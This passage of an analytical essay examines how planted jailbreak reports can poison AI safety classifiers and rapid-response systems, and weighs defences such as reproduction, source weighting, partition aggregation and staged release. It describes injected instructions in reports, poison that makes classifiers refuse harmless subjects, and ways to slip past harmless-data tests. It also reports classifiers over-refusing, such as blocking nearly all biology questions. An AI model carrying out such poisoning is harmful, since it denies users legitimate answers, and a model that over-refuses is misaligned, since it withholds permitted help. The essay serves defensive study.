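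Huang and colleagues doubt that either defence would stop a stronger attacker. They wrote their injections by hand and did not adapt them to the defences, while other researchers have defeated both SecAlign and several detectors with attacks tailored to them. Huang and colleagues expect automated methods to find an injection that works on any variant writer, but they did not try such an attack.

They also tried planted reports without injected instructions. At a poisoning rate of 1%, these caused false positives on 9.5% of harmless queries about ChatGPT, 6% of those about Claude and 8.5% of those about Gemini. These results are the closest to a test of correctly labelled poison in a jailbreak classifier. The results suggest that the false labels caused most of the damage in the main experiment, although wrongly refusing this many harmless queries about a product could still hurt its maker.

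The researchers did not test any production system. Before publishing, they informed the companies they thought might be affected. A company's own classifier could be easier or harder to poison than Llama Guard 4, depending on who chooses the reports, how much harmless data it trains on and what tests a new version must pass.

### Does reporting a jailbreak waste it?

Somebody who has a working jailbreak can use it or sell it, but if they report it, the company may block it. The best jailbreaks take a lot of work. Anthropic held a public contest to break an earlier set of classifiers, and 339 people got an answer to the first of eight forbidden questions. Only four got answers to all eight, taking an average of about 50 hours. In its 2025 report, Anthropic offered rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for jailbreaks that worked across a range of such questions. At 50 hours each, 18 separate discoveries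 would take 900 hours.

But an attacker doesn't need 18 separate discoveries, because all the planted reports in Huang and colleagues' main experiment used the same strategy, for which an automated tool had already produced 300 jailbreaks. The attacker would give up only that one strategy, and could use one that somebody else had published. Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. An attacker who reported one on such a day would be revealing something the company was about to fix anyway.

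How much an attacker loses by reporting a jailbreak also depends on the attacker's goal. A firm that wants a chatbot to refuse questions about its competitor may have no other use for a jailbreak, so it loses nothing by reporting one. It could also claim a reward, though that would probably leave a record of who was paid. Huang and colleagues also made the classifier miss attacks, including kinds it had just learned to block, so a jailbreak may still work after it is reported.

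The obvious choice for such an attacker would be to report minor jailbreaks that take little effort to find, but companies may not retrain on them. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks gives the lowest rating to those that provide no more than existing tools do. The Amazon technique did lead to retraining, even though less capable models could find the same software flaws, but that case was unusual because the government intervened.

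The objection is therefore strongest for an attacker who wants to misuse a well-protected model and has found a rare jailbreak for it, and much weaker for one who only wants the classifier to block harmless requests.

### Speed, usefulness and resistance to poisoning

Huang and colleagues conclude that rapid response systems can't have three things at once: fast adaptation to new threats, the strong generalisation that keeps a classifier useful, and resistance to manipulated training data. They do not prove this, as Venkataraman and colleagues proved their bounds for signature generators. The conclusion depends on three premises:

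1. A defender can't adapt quickly without training on reports that it has barely checked.
2. The generalisation that makes a classifier useful also spreads the effects of poison.
3. Any measure that stops poisoning makes the system slower or less useful.

The companies' own figures suggest that defenders have time to check reports before updating. Anthropic could make and evaluate a classifier in under three hours, but deployment sometimes took days, so an hour spent examining the reports would add little to the delay. Sangfor's staff confirm every new threat, and the update still takes no more than a day. Checking is harder when only one report describes a new strategy, because the defender has nothing to compare it with. Discarding that report would leave the classifier unable to recognise the strategy.

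There is better evidence that generalisation spreads poison. The classifier applied what it had learned from planted exam questions to questions from a different exam. A classifier that recognised only exact copies would not have done this, but it would also have missed most variants of a jailbreak. How far the poison spreads also depends on the rest of the training set. When Sangfor's system learns a new jailbreak style or harmful topic, it also generates harmless requests in that style or about that topic. Ming and colleagues designed these examples to prevent ordinary false positives, but the examples might also weaken attacks on a format or a subject by contradicting the poison.

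Huang and colleagues are sceptical about adding harmless data. Their attack on general queries succeeded even though the classifier had trained on 3,000 harmless queries from the same collection of conversations, and they think a defender might need vastly more. But they used a general sample and did not test harmless examples chosen to match each reported jailbreak, which would counter a narrow attack much more efficiently.

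It is unclear whether resisting poisoning must make the defence slower or the classifier less useful. Using SecAlign to write the variants removed the false positives in one test, but the result doesn't show whether those variants were worse for teaching the classifier to catch jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues suspect that a specialised model would write variants less well than the most capable models. The difference may be modest, because Peng and colleagues achieved their main results with another Llama model of the same size as SecAlign. Stronger injections might defeat SecAlign, but that wouldn't show that every adequate defence is slow or makes the classifier less useful.

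Releasing a model quickly can make it less useful for a while, even without poisoning. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so that it could release the model sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with advice from experts, and retrained it. In tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. Anthropic could correct the problem because it knew which subject it was blocking. If planted reports had taught a company's classifier to refuse law questions, the company would first have to discover that it was refusing them.

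## Checking reports and limiting the rules learned from them

Planted reports do no harm if a defender discards them before learning from them, or if too few remain to change any verdict. A defender can also catch a bad rule in testing or withdraw it soon after release. Each of these defences misses some poisoning attempts, and most also slow or weaken the response to genuine attacks.

### Reproducing the attack

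The most direct way to check a report is to repeat the attack. A defender can run a reported file on an isolated machine, or send a reported jailbreak to the model it reportedly works on. Taint analysis does much the same for network attacks. In Kaspersky's 2010 test, running the files would have helped to expose the harmless ones. But nobody can repeat a scan that took place last week, and poison made of real, correctly labelled attacks passes the check.

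Software maintainers use the same check on reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of the data transfer tool curl, asks reporters to include a reproducer, a self-contained script that triggers the flaw. If they don't, the maintainers have to write one themselves.

In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for flaws, sent curl 45 vulnerability reports with reproducers. Curl's maintainers confirmed only five as vulnerabilities. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. A reproducer shows what the software does, but somebody still has to judge whether that is dangerous. Similarly, a working jailbreak doesn't show which of its features a filter should learn.

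A defender can test which parts of a jailbreak matter by deleting them and trying it again. If the model still complies without a paragraph, the jailbreak didn't need it, and the defender can leave it out of the training data. This could remove many misleading features and injected instructions. Testing each sentence this way is slow, because a jailbreak of 40 sentences needs at least 40 trials, and more if the model's answers vary. An attacker can also build the misleading feature into the part that makes the jailbreak work, for instance by setting the whole request in a law exam.

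### Weighting sources by their record

A defender who can't check every report may give more weight to sources that have been right before. One simple score is

weight = (correct reports + 1) / (all checked reports + 2)

A new source starts with a weight of 0.5, and a source with 98 correct reports out of 98 has a weight of 0.99. This weighting discourages careless reporting, but a patient attacker can earn a high weight by copying accurate reports from public feeds. If the attacker then sends one false report and the defender discovers it, the weight falls only to 0.98.

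Defenders can penalise errors more heavily, though honest sources make errors too. They can also give credit only for reports that nobody else has made, since a copied report is weak evidence of the source's own judgement. But attackers could still launch minor attacks themselves and be the first to report them.

An account with a good record can still post false reports if somebody steals it. Khurana and colleagues cite a false message about explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account, after which the Dow Jones share index fell 145 points in two minutes.

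Relying on a source's record also puts newcomers at a disadvantage. According to Stenberg, most people who report flaws to curl have never reported one to the project before, and many use pseudonyms. A rule that ignored unknown reporters would discard many genuine findings. It is safer to use a source's record to decide how carefully to check a report than to decide whether to accept it.

An attacker with a bad record can open a new account. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, Stenberg tried to reduce AI-written reports by making reporters declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning them didn't work well either, because they could create a new account the next day. Identity checks or deposits make false identities harder to create, but they also put off honest volunteers.

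### Capping each source

A cap limits how many training examples any one source can supply, however good its record. If an attack needs 60 planted examples and the defender accepts at most five from each source, the attacker needs 12 accounts. How serious an obstacle that is depends on what an account costs.

The cap has to count examples after expansion. If it counts reports, and a model turns each report into 300 variants, a source with five reports supplies 1,500 examples.

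A cap also discards honest work. A research team that finds 200 versions of a jailbreak could contribute only five of them. The loss may be small when the versions are similar.

### Partition aggregation

A cap doesn't limit how much damage each accepted example can do. Partition aggregation does, by training many classifiers on separate groups of reports and letting them vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved how many planted examples such a vote can withstand. With 51 classifiers, it works like this:

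1. A hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a report into a number, assigns each report to one of 51 groups.
2. The defender trains a separate classifier on each group.
3. All 51 classifiers judge each new request, and the majority verdict wins.

Suppose 40 classifiers call a request harmless and 11 call it an attack. A planted report goes into only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Each changed vote narrows the gap by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. After 14 changes the vote is 26 to 25, and the request still gets through. A fifteenth would make it 25 to 26. In general, *k* planted reports cannot change the verdict if

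winning votes − losing votes ≥ 2*k* + 1

Here the gap is 29, so *k* can be as high as 14.

The defender doesn't need to know which reports are poisoned or how the poison works. If the training set contains no more than 14 planted reports, the verdict on this request is the same as it would have been without them. The guarantee covers false labels, red herrings and hidden triggers alike, but it has several conditions:

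- A report's group depends only on the report itself, so that adding one report doesn't move others.
- Training on the same group always gives the same classifier. Levine and Feizi sorted the data and fixed the random settings to ensure this.
- Attackers can't influence anything the classifiers share. If all 51 start from the same poisoned model, they may all make the same mistake.

Each request has its own vote, so each has its own guarantee. A verdict that wins by 27 votes to 24 is safe from only one planted report. The guarantee also doesn't mean the original verdict was right.

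A single source could overturn the verdict in the example by sending 15 reports, if each fell into a different group. The defender can prevent this by putting all reports from one source in the same group. The guarantee then covers up to 14 dishonest sources, however many reports each one sends. But the groups become uneven if a few sources supply most of the reports, and an attacker with 15 accounts could still overturn the verdict.

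Spreading a report's variants across groups also weakens the guarantee. If a model writes three variants of each report and they go into three different groups, each planted report can change three votes, so the defence withstands only four planted reports instead of 14. A report with hundreds of variants could reach every group. To prevent this, the defender should assign each report to a group before the model writes its variants, and keep the variants in that group. The model should also work on one report at a time, or an instruction injected into one report could affect the variants of another.

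Defenders can manage overlap if they plan it. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a defence that sends each training example to several classifiers in a fixed pattern, with a guarantee that accounts for the overlap.

### What the vote costs

The vote limits honest reporters as much as attackers. Suppose a new jailbreak appears and 40 of the 51 classifiers label it harmless. Fourteen reports can't change that verdict, whether genuine or planted. The defence needs at least 15, all in different groups, whereas a single classifier might learn the jailbreak from one report. A defender could block exact copies at once and use the vote for everything else, but exact matching would miss most variants.

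Each classifier also has less data to learn from. The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results on images. The last column shows how many training images an attacker could plant or delete with the vote still guaranteed to be correct on half of the test images.

| Training images | Groups | Accuracy without poison | Planted or deleted images withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
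| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more groups raises the largest possible guarantee, which is about half the number of groups. But if the groups become too small, the classifiers make more mistakes and disagree, which narrows the gap between the votes. Twenty examples are enough to learn to classify digits, but not photographs. Splitting a jailbreak classifier's 6,000 training examples into 51 groups would leave about 118 in each. The classifier could do better if every group also used the same harmless examples, provided attackers could not influence them.

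Levine and Feizi got much stronger guarantees against attackers who can change only labels, and *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) also concerns such attackers. People who supply attack reports write the reports' contents, so these guarantees don't apply to them.

The trade-off may be unavoidable. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), the amount of poison any defence can withstand is roughly proportional to the size of the training set divided by the number of clean examples needed to learn the task. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation is already close to the best possible defence when it uses the most efficient learner. Collecting more data or using a learner that needs fewer examples would then help more than improving the voting method.

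Training many classifiers need not take long. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, made each classifier smaller as they added more. Training 16 small image classifiers took 2.9 hours, against 5.3 hours for one large one. But classifying 50,000 images took about six to eight times as long, which matters for a filter that must screen every request.

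*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the method to language models. In practical tests, splitting the data and voting cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%, but here too the defence required much more computing, in this case to generate each answer.

A defence that retrains every week could group reports by date instead. Wang and Feizi mention a method like this that resists attacks that are too short or start too late to affect enough classifiers. A two-week attack would affect only the classifiers trained on those two weeks. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes an older defence for network intrusion detectors, in which such classifiers vote on which training examples look suspicious. Grouping by date requires accurate dates, and an attacker who sends a few reports every week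 could still reach every group.

### Testing rules on harmless data

The obvious way to test a newly learned rule is to run it on stored harmless traffic and reject it if it blocks too much. This catches rules that block common activity, but Chung and Mok showed two ways around the test in *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007).

Two attacks can get past a test that checks new rules against a stored collection of harmless traffic. In the first, the attacker induces a rule that blocks harmless traffic of a kind that hasn't appeared yet. For example, a news site may put the date in the address of each page. A rule that matches next month's date blocks nothing in the stored collection, but starts blocking the site's new pages when the month begins. In the second, the attacker induces many rules that each block too little harmless traffic to fail the test, but together block a lot. Against Polygraph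 and Hamsa, these attacks could block from 10% to all of the requests to CNN, Amazon and Google.

Fresher data would help against the first attack but make it easier for attackers to plant requests in the collection, which is why Polygraph recommends month-old traffic. A defender could require each rule to pass one test on old data and another on recent data.

Test sets of harmless questions for AI classifiers have the same two weaknesses. A set collected in June contains no questions about a product launched in September, so planted reports could teach a classifier to block those questions without affecting its test results. An attacker could also target a series of narrow subjects, one update at a time. Suppose a company accepts a new classifier if refusals rise by no more than 0.1 percentage points, and each poisoned update adds 0.1. After ten updates, all of which passed, refusals have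 risen by one percentage point. Comparing each version with a fixed earlier one would reveal the total increase.

Defenders of AI models have the advantage of being able to write harmless test questions instead of waiting to collect them. Suppose they write 30 on each of 1,000 subjects. If a classifier normally refuses 0.38% of harmless questions in every subject, it would refuse three or more out of 30 by chance in only about one subject in 5,000. The defenders would therefore easily notice if it began refusing nearly all law questions. In practice, some subjects have much higher refusal rates than others, so defenders should compare each subject with its own earlier results. The test could also miss a planted report that targets a subject they didn't think to include.

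Counting only successful attacks can make a bad defence look good. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests defences for a system that answers questions about building rules. Six of the seven set-ups met the paper's target for reducing successful attacks. But the defences applied when the system writes its answers met the target by refusing most questions, which cut accuracy on unpoisoned data by 58 to 74 percentage points. An attacker who wanted the system to refuse people's questions would have achieved that through the defence itself.

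### Rejecting harmful examples

The same kind of test can find the examples responsible for a bad rule. In a method called Reject On Negative Impact, the defender trains a classifier with and without a particular example, compares the results on a trusted test set, and discards the example if it causes too many extra errors.

In a small experiment on SpamBayes, this method caught all the huge emails full of common words and rejected no ordinary spam. With a test set of 50 messages, each attack email caused an average of at least 6.8 extra errors on legitimate mail, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4. The method couldn't distinguish ordinary spam from emails that targeted a single expected message, because that message wasn't in the test set.

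A later version looks for examples that cause one particular error. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out that this requires the defender to know the target. That makes it more useful for investigating a complaint than for preventing an attack. Both versions can miss examples that do little damage individually but a lot together, as *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* notes.

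Computing time grows with the number of reports. If each retraining takes half an hour, testing 300 reports one at a time takes 150 hours. Testing all the reports from one source together is faster and can also reveal damage that no report causes on its own.

### Allowlists

An allowlist is a list of things that an automated rule must never block, such as a company's payment provider, major banks or the fingerprints of important system files. An allowlist would have stopped firewalls from blocking the banks in 2019, regardless of what the reports contained. It is cheap and works immediately, but it protects only those whom somebody thought to include, so a small printing firm would probably be left out.

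Allowlists can also let attacks through. A file fingerprint is fairly safe to allow, since any change to the file changes its fingerprint. An address is riskier because an attacker may take over the machine that uses it or rent space on it. If evidence against an allowed address appears later, the defence could alert a person instead of ignoring the evidence.

An allowlist for a jailbreak classifier is hard to make. If the classifier let through every request about law, attackers would write their jailbreaks as law questions. The company could exempt customers whose identity and work it has checked, but this would not help ordinary users.

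### Releasing and withdrawing rules

In observation mode, a new rule runs on live traffic but only records what it would have blocked. This gives the defender a much larger and more recent sample than a stored test set.

Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests a day, 1,000 of them about law. A poisoned classifier that would block 98% of the requests about law would add almost 1,000 refusals. If ordinary retraining also adds 2,000 refusals on other subjects, about a third of the new refusals concern law. Staff who read 50 of the requests that only the new classifier would block would probably notice how many were about law. However, observation mode can't reveal a hidden trigger that nobody uses during the trial, and the old classifier keeps missing the new attack until the trial ends. Staff also have to read customers' requests, which may be private.

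Staged release applies the rule to a small share of users first. This limits the damage from a rule that blocks almost everything, but it isn't a good way to find a narrow fault. In the example, a release to 1% of traffic would test the rule on only ten law questions a day.

Giving a rule an expiry date limits how long an undetected mistake can last. A block on an address might end after a week unless new evidence arrives, so an attacker would have to keep sending false reports to maintain it. But an attacker whose address was rightly blocked could wait out the week. For a classifier, expiry means leaving old reports out of the next training set, which may let old jailbreaks work again.

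To withdraw a rule, the defender has to know which reports it came from. This is easy for a rule about a single address if the defender keeps a record of the report. A classifier is harder to correct because it combines thousands of examples, and returning to last month's version would also discard what it has since learned from genuine reports. If the defender has recorded which report each variant came from, it can delete the bad report and its variants, then retrain. With partition aggregation, it has to retrain only the classifier for that report's group.

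The people a rule blocks are often the first to notice a mistake, so they need to know that an automated rule blocked them and where to appeal. The appeal should reach somebody who can see the original evidence and correct every copy of the rule. Attackers can appeal too, so the defender shouldn't remove a well-supported block just because somebody asks.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled less serious vulnerability reports in public, and anyone can challenge an assessment. Stenberg hopes outsiders will help assess and fix the flaws, but acknowledges that attackers also learn about them sooner. A public blocklist has a similar trade-off, because attackers can also use it to see which of their addresses to abandon.

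### How long to wait

Checks take time, and genuine attacks continue while a rule waits. A simple model can compare the two risks. Let:

- *p* be the chance that the new rule is poisoned
- *a* be the harm per hour from attacks that a good rule would stop
- *T* be the number of hours the check takes
- *d* be the chance that the check catches a poisoned rule
- *h* be the harm per hour from a poisoned rule
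- *L* be the number of hours before somebody withdraws a poisoned rule after its release

The expected harm of each choice is then:

- Waiting for the check: (1 − *p*) × *a* × *T*
- Deploying at once: *p* × *d* × *h* × *L*

The second formula includes *d* because waiting prevents harm only from poisoned rules that the check would catch.

Suppose 1% of new rules are poisoned, a check takes four hours and catches 80% of them, and a poisoned rule otherwise lasts two weeks, or 336 hours. In these invented cases, one unit of harm is one wrongly refused request:

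| Case | *a* | *h* | Harm from waiting | Harm from deploying at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fast-spreading worm | 1,000 | 10 | 3,960 | 27 | Deploy |
| A rare jailbreak | 2 | 10 | 8 | 27 | Wait |
| Malware at a shared address | 50 | 1,000 | 198 | 2,688 | Wait |

The worm does so much damage that deploying a rule immediately is better than waiting for the check, unless more than about 60% of such rules are poisoned. For the rare jailbreak, waiting is better if more than 0.3% are poisoned, and it would be worth waiting up to about 13 hours.

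Defenders can do less checking if they can correct mistakes quickly. If the defender could withdraw a bad block on the shared address within four hours, the expected harm from deploying at once would fall from 2,688 to 32, and waiting would no longer be worthwhile. But somebody would have to notice the mistake in that time, which is much more likely when 299 websites go offline than when a chatbot refuses a few law questions.

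The model treats *p* as fixed, but attackers can respond to the defender's policy. If a company skips its checks during emergencies, an attacker has a reason to cause an emergency, or to hide poisoned reports among the genuine ones that arrive during an existing emergency. A sensible compromise is a temporary, narrow rule, such as blocking exact copies of the attack for a day while the defender checks the broader rule.

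Curl's maintainers faced a similar choice in September 2026, when they received a report of one of curl's worst flaws in a long time and confirmed it within hours. Stenberg says they shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six instead of publishing a fix immediately, because they didn't want to cause new problems by rushing. They also thought a successful attack was unlikely, which corresponds to a low *a* in the model.

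### Human review as a limited resource

In the model, a check always takes four hours, but people can review only so many reports. Suppose a team receives 50 reports a day and can check 40. After 30 days, 300 reports are waiting, and a new one waits seven and a half days. For the rare jailbreak, the expected harm from waiting rises from 8 to about 356, far more than the 27 from deploying without a check. A flood of reports can therefore make it reasonable to stop checking them, even if none are poisoned.

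This happened quickly to curl, which used to run a bug bounty, a programme that pays people who report genuine vulnerabilities. During 2025 it received more and more AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Stenberg (2025) reported in his newsletter *Daniel's week* that curl had received twelve submissions through the reporting platform HackerOne in one December week and confirmed none of them. According to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, seven more arrived within 16 hours in January 2026, bringing the total for the year to 20. Some described real bugs but none a vulnerability, and the team still had to investigate them all. Curl ended the bounty at the end of January.

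The invented reports nearly disappeared that spring, but the workload grew. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that curl was receiving reports about twice as fast as in 2025. Of these, 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common. Almost all the reporters now used AI. Asked what curl had changed, Stenberg answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In a poll he called unscientific, maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend.

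Accurate reports were harder to deal with than false ones, because the team felt obliged to fix the flaws. Stenberg, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that by late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. About halfway through that release cycle, the team already had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities to announce (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). Stenberg wrote in his 5 June newsletter that the reports had kept him from reviewing other changes to curl. He then announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, according to Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*.

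These reports didn't train an automated defence, and there is no sign that anybody sent them to harm curl. But a team that checks jailbreak reports also has limited time, and an attacker could deliberately fill it with genuine but trivial jailbreaks. Requiring a reproducer no longer does much to limit the number of reports, because an AI model can write one from what Stenberg calls "a prompt or two". A reproducer still saves the reviewer work, as does a short explanation written by a person. Stenberg asks reporters to put that explanation first because AI-written reports often run to hundreds of lines.

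Reviewers should spend most of their time on the reports that could do the most damage if false. They should carefully read the first report of a new jailbreak strategy, because a model may turn it into hundreds of training examples. They should also carefully read any report that would get an address blocked if many people share that address. Further reports of a familiar strategy matter less, so the team can check a random sample of them.

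Even a small sample can be useful. If 18 of 300 reports are planted and a reviewer reads 30 at random, there is an 86% chance that at least one of the 30 is planted. Finding it would be a reason to examine similar reports and everything else from the same source. The reviewer still has to recognise it, which should be fairly easy if the report contains an injected instruction and much harder if it is a real jailbreak about law.
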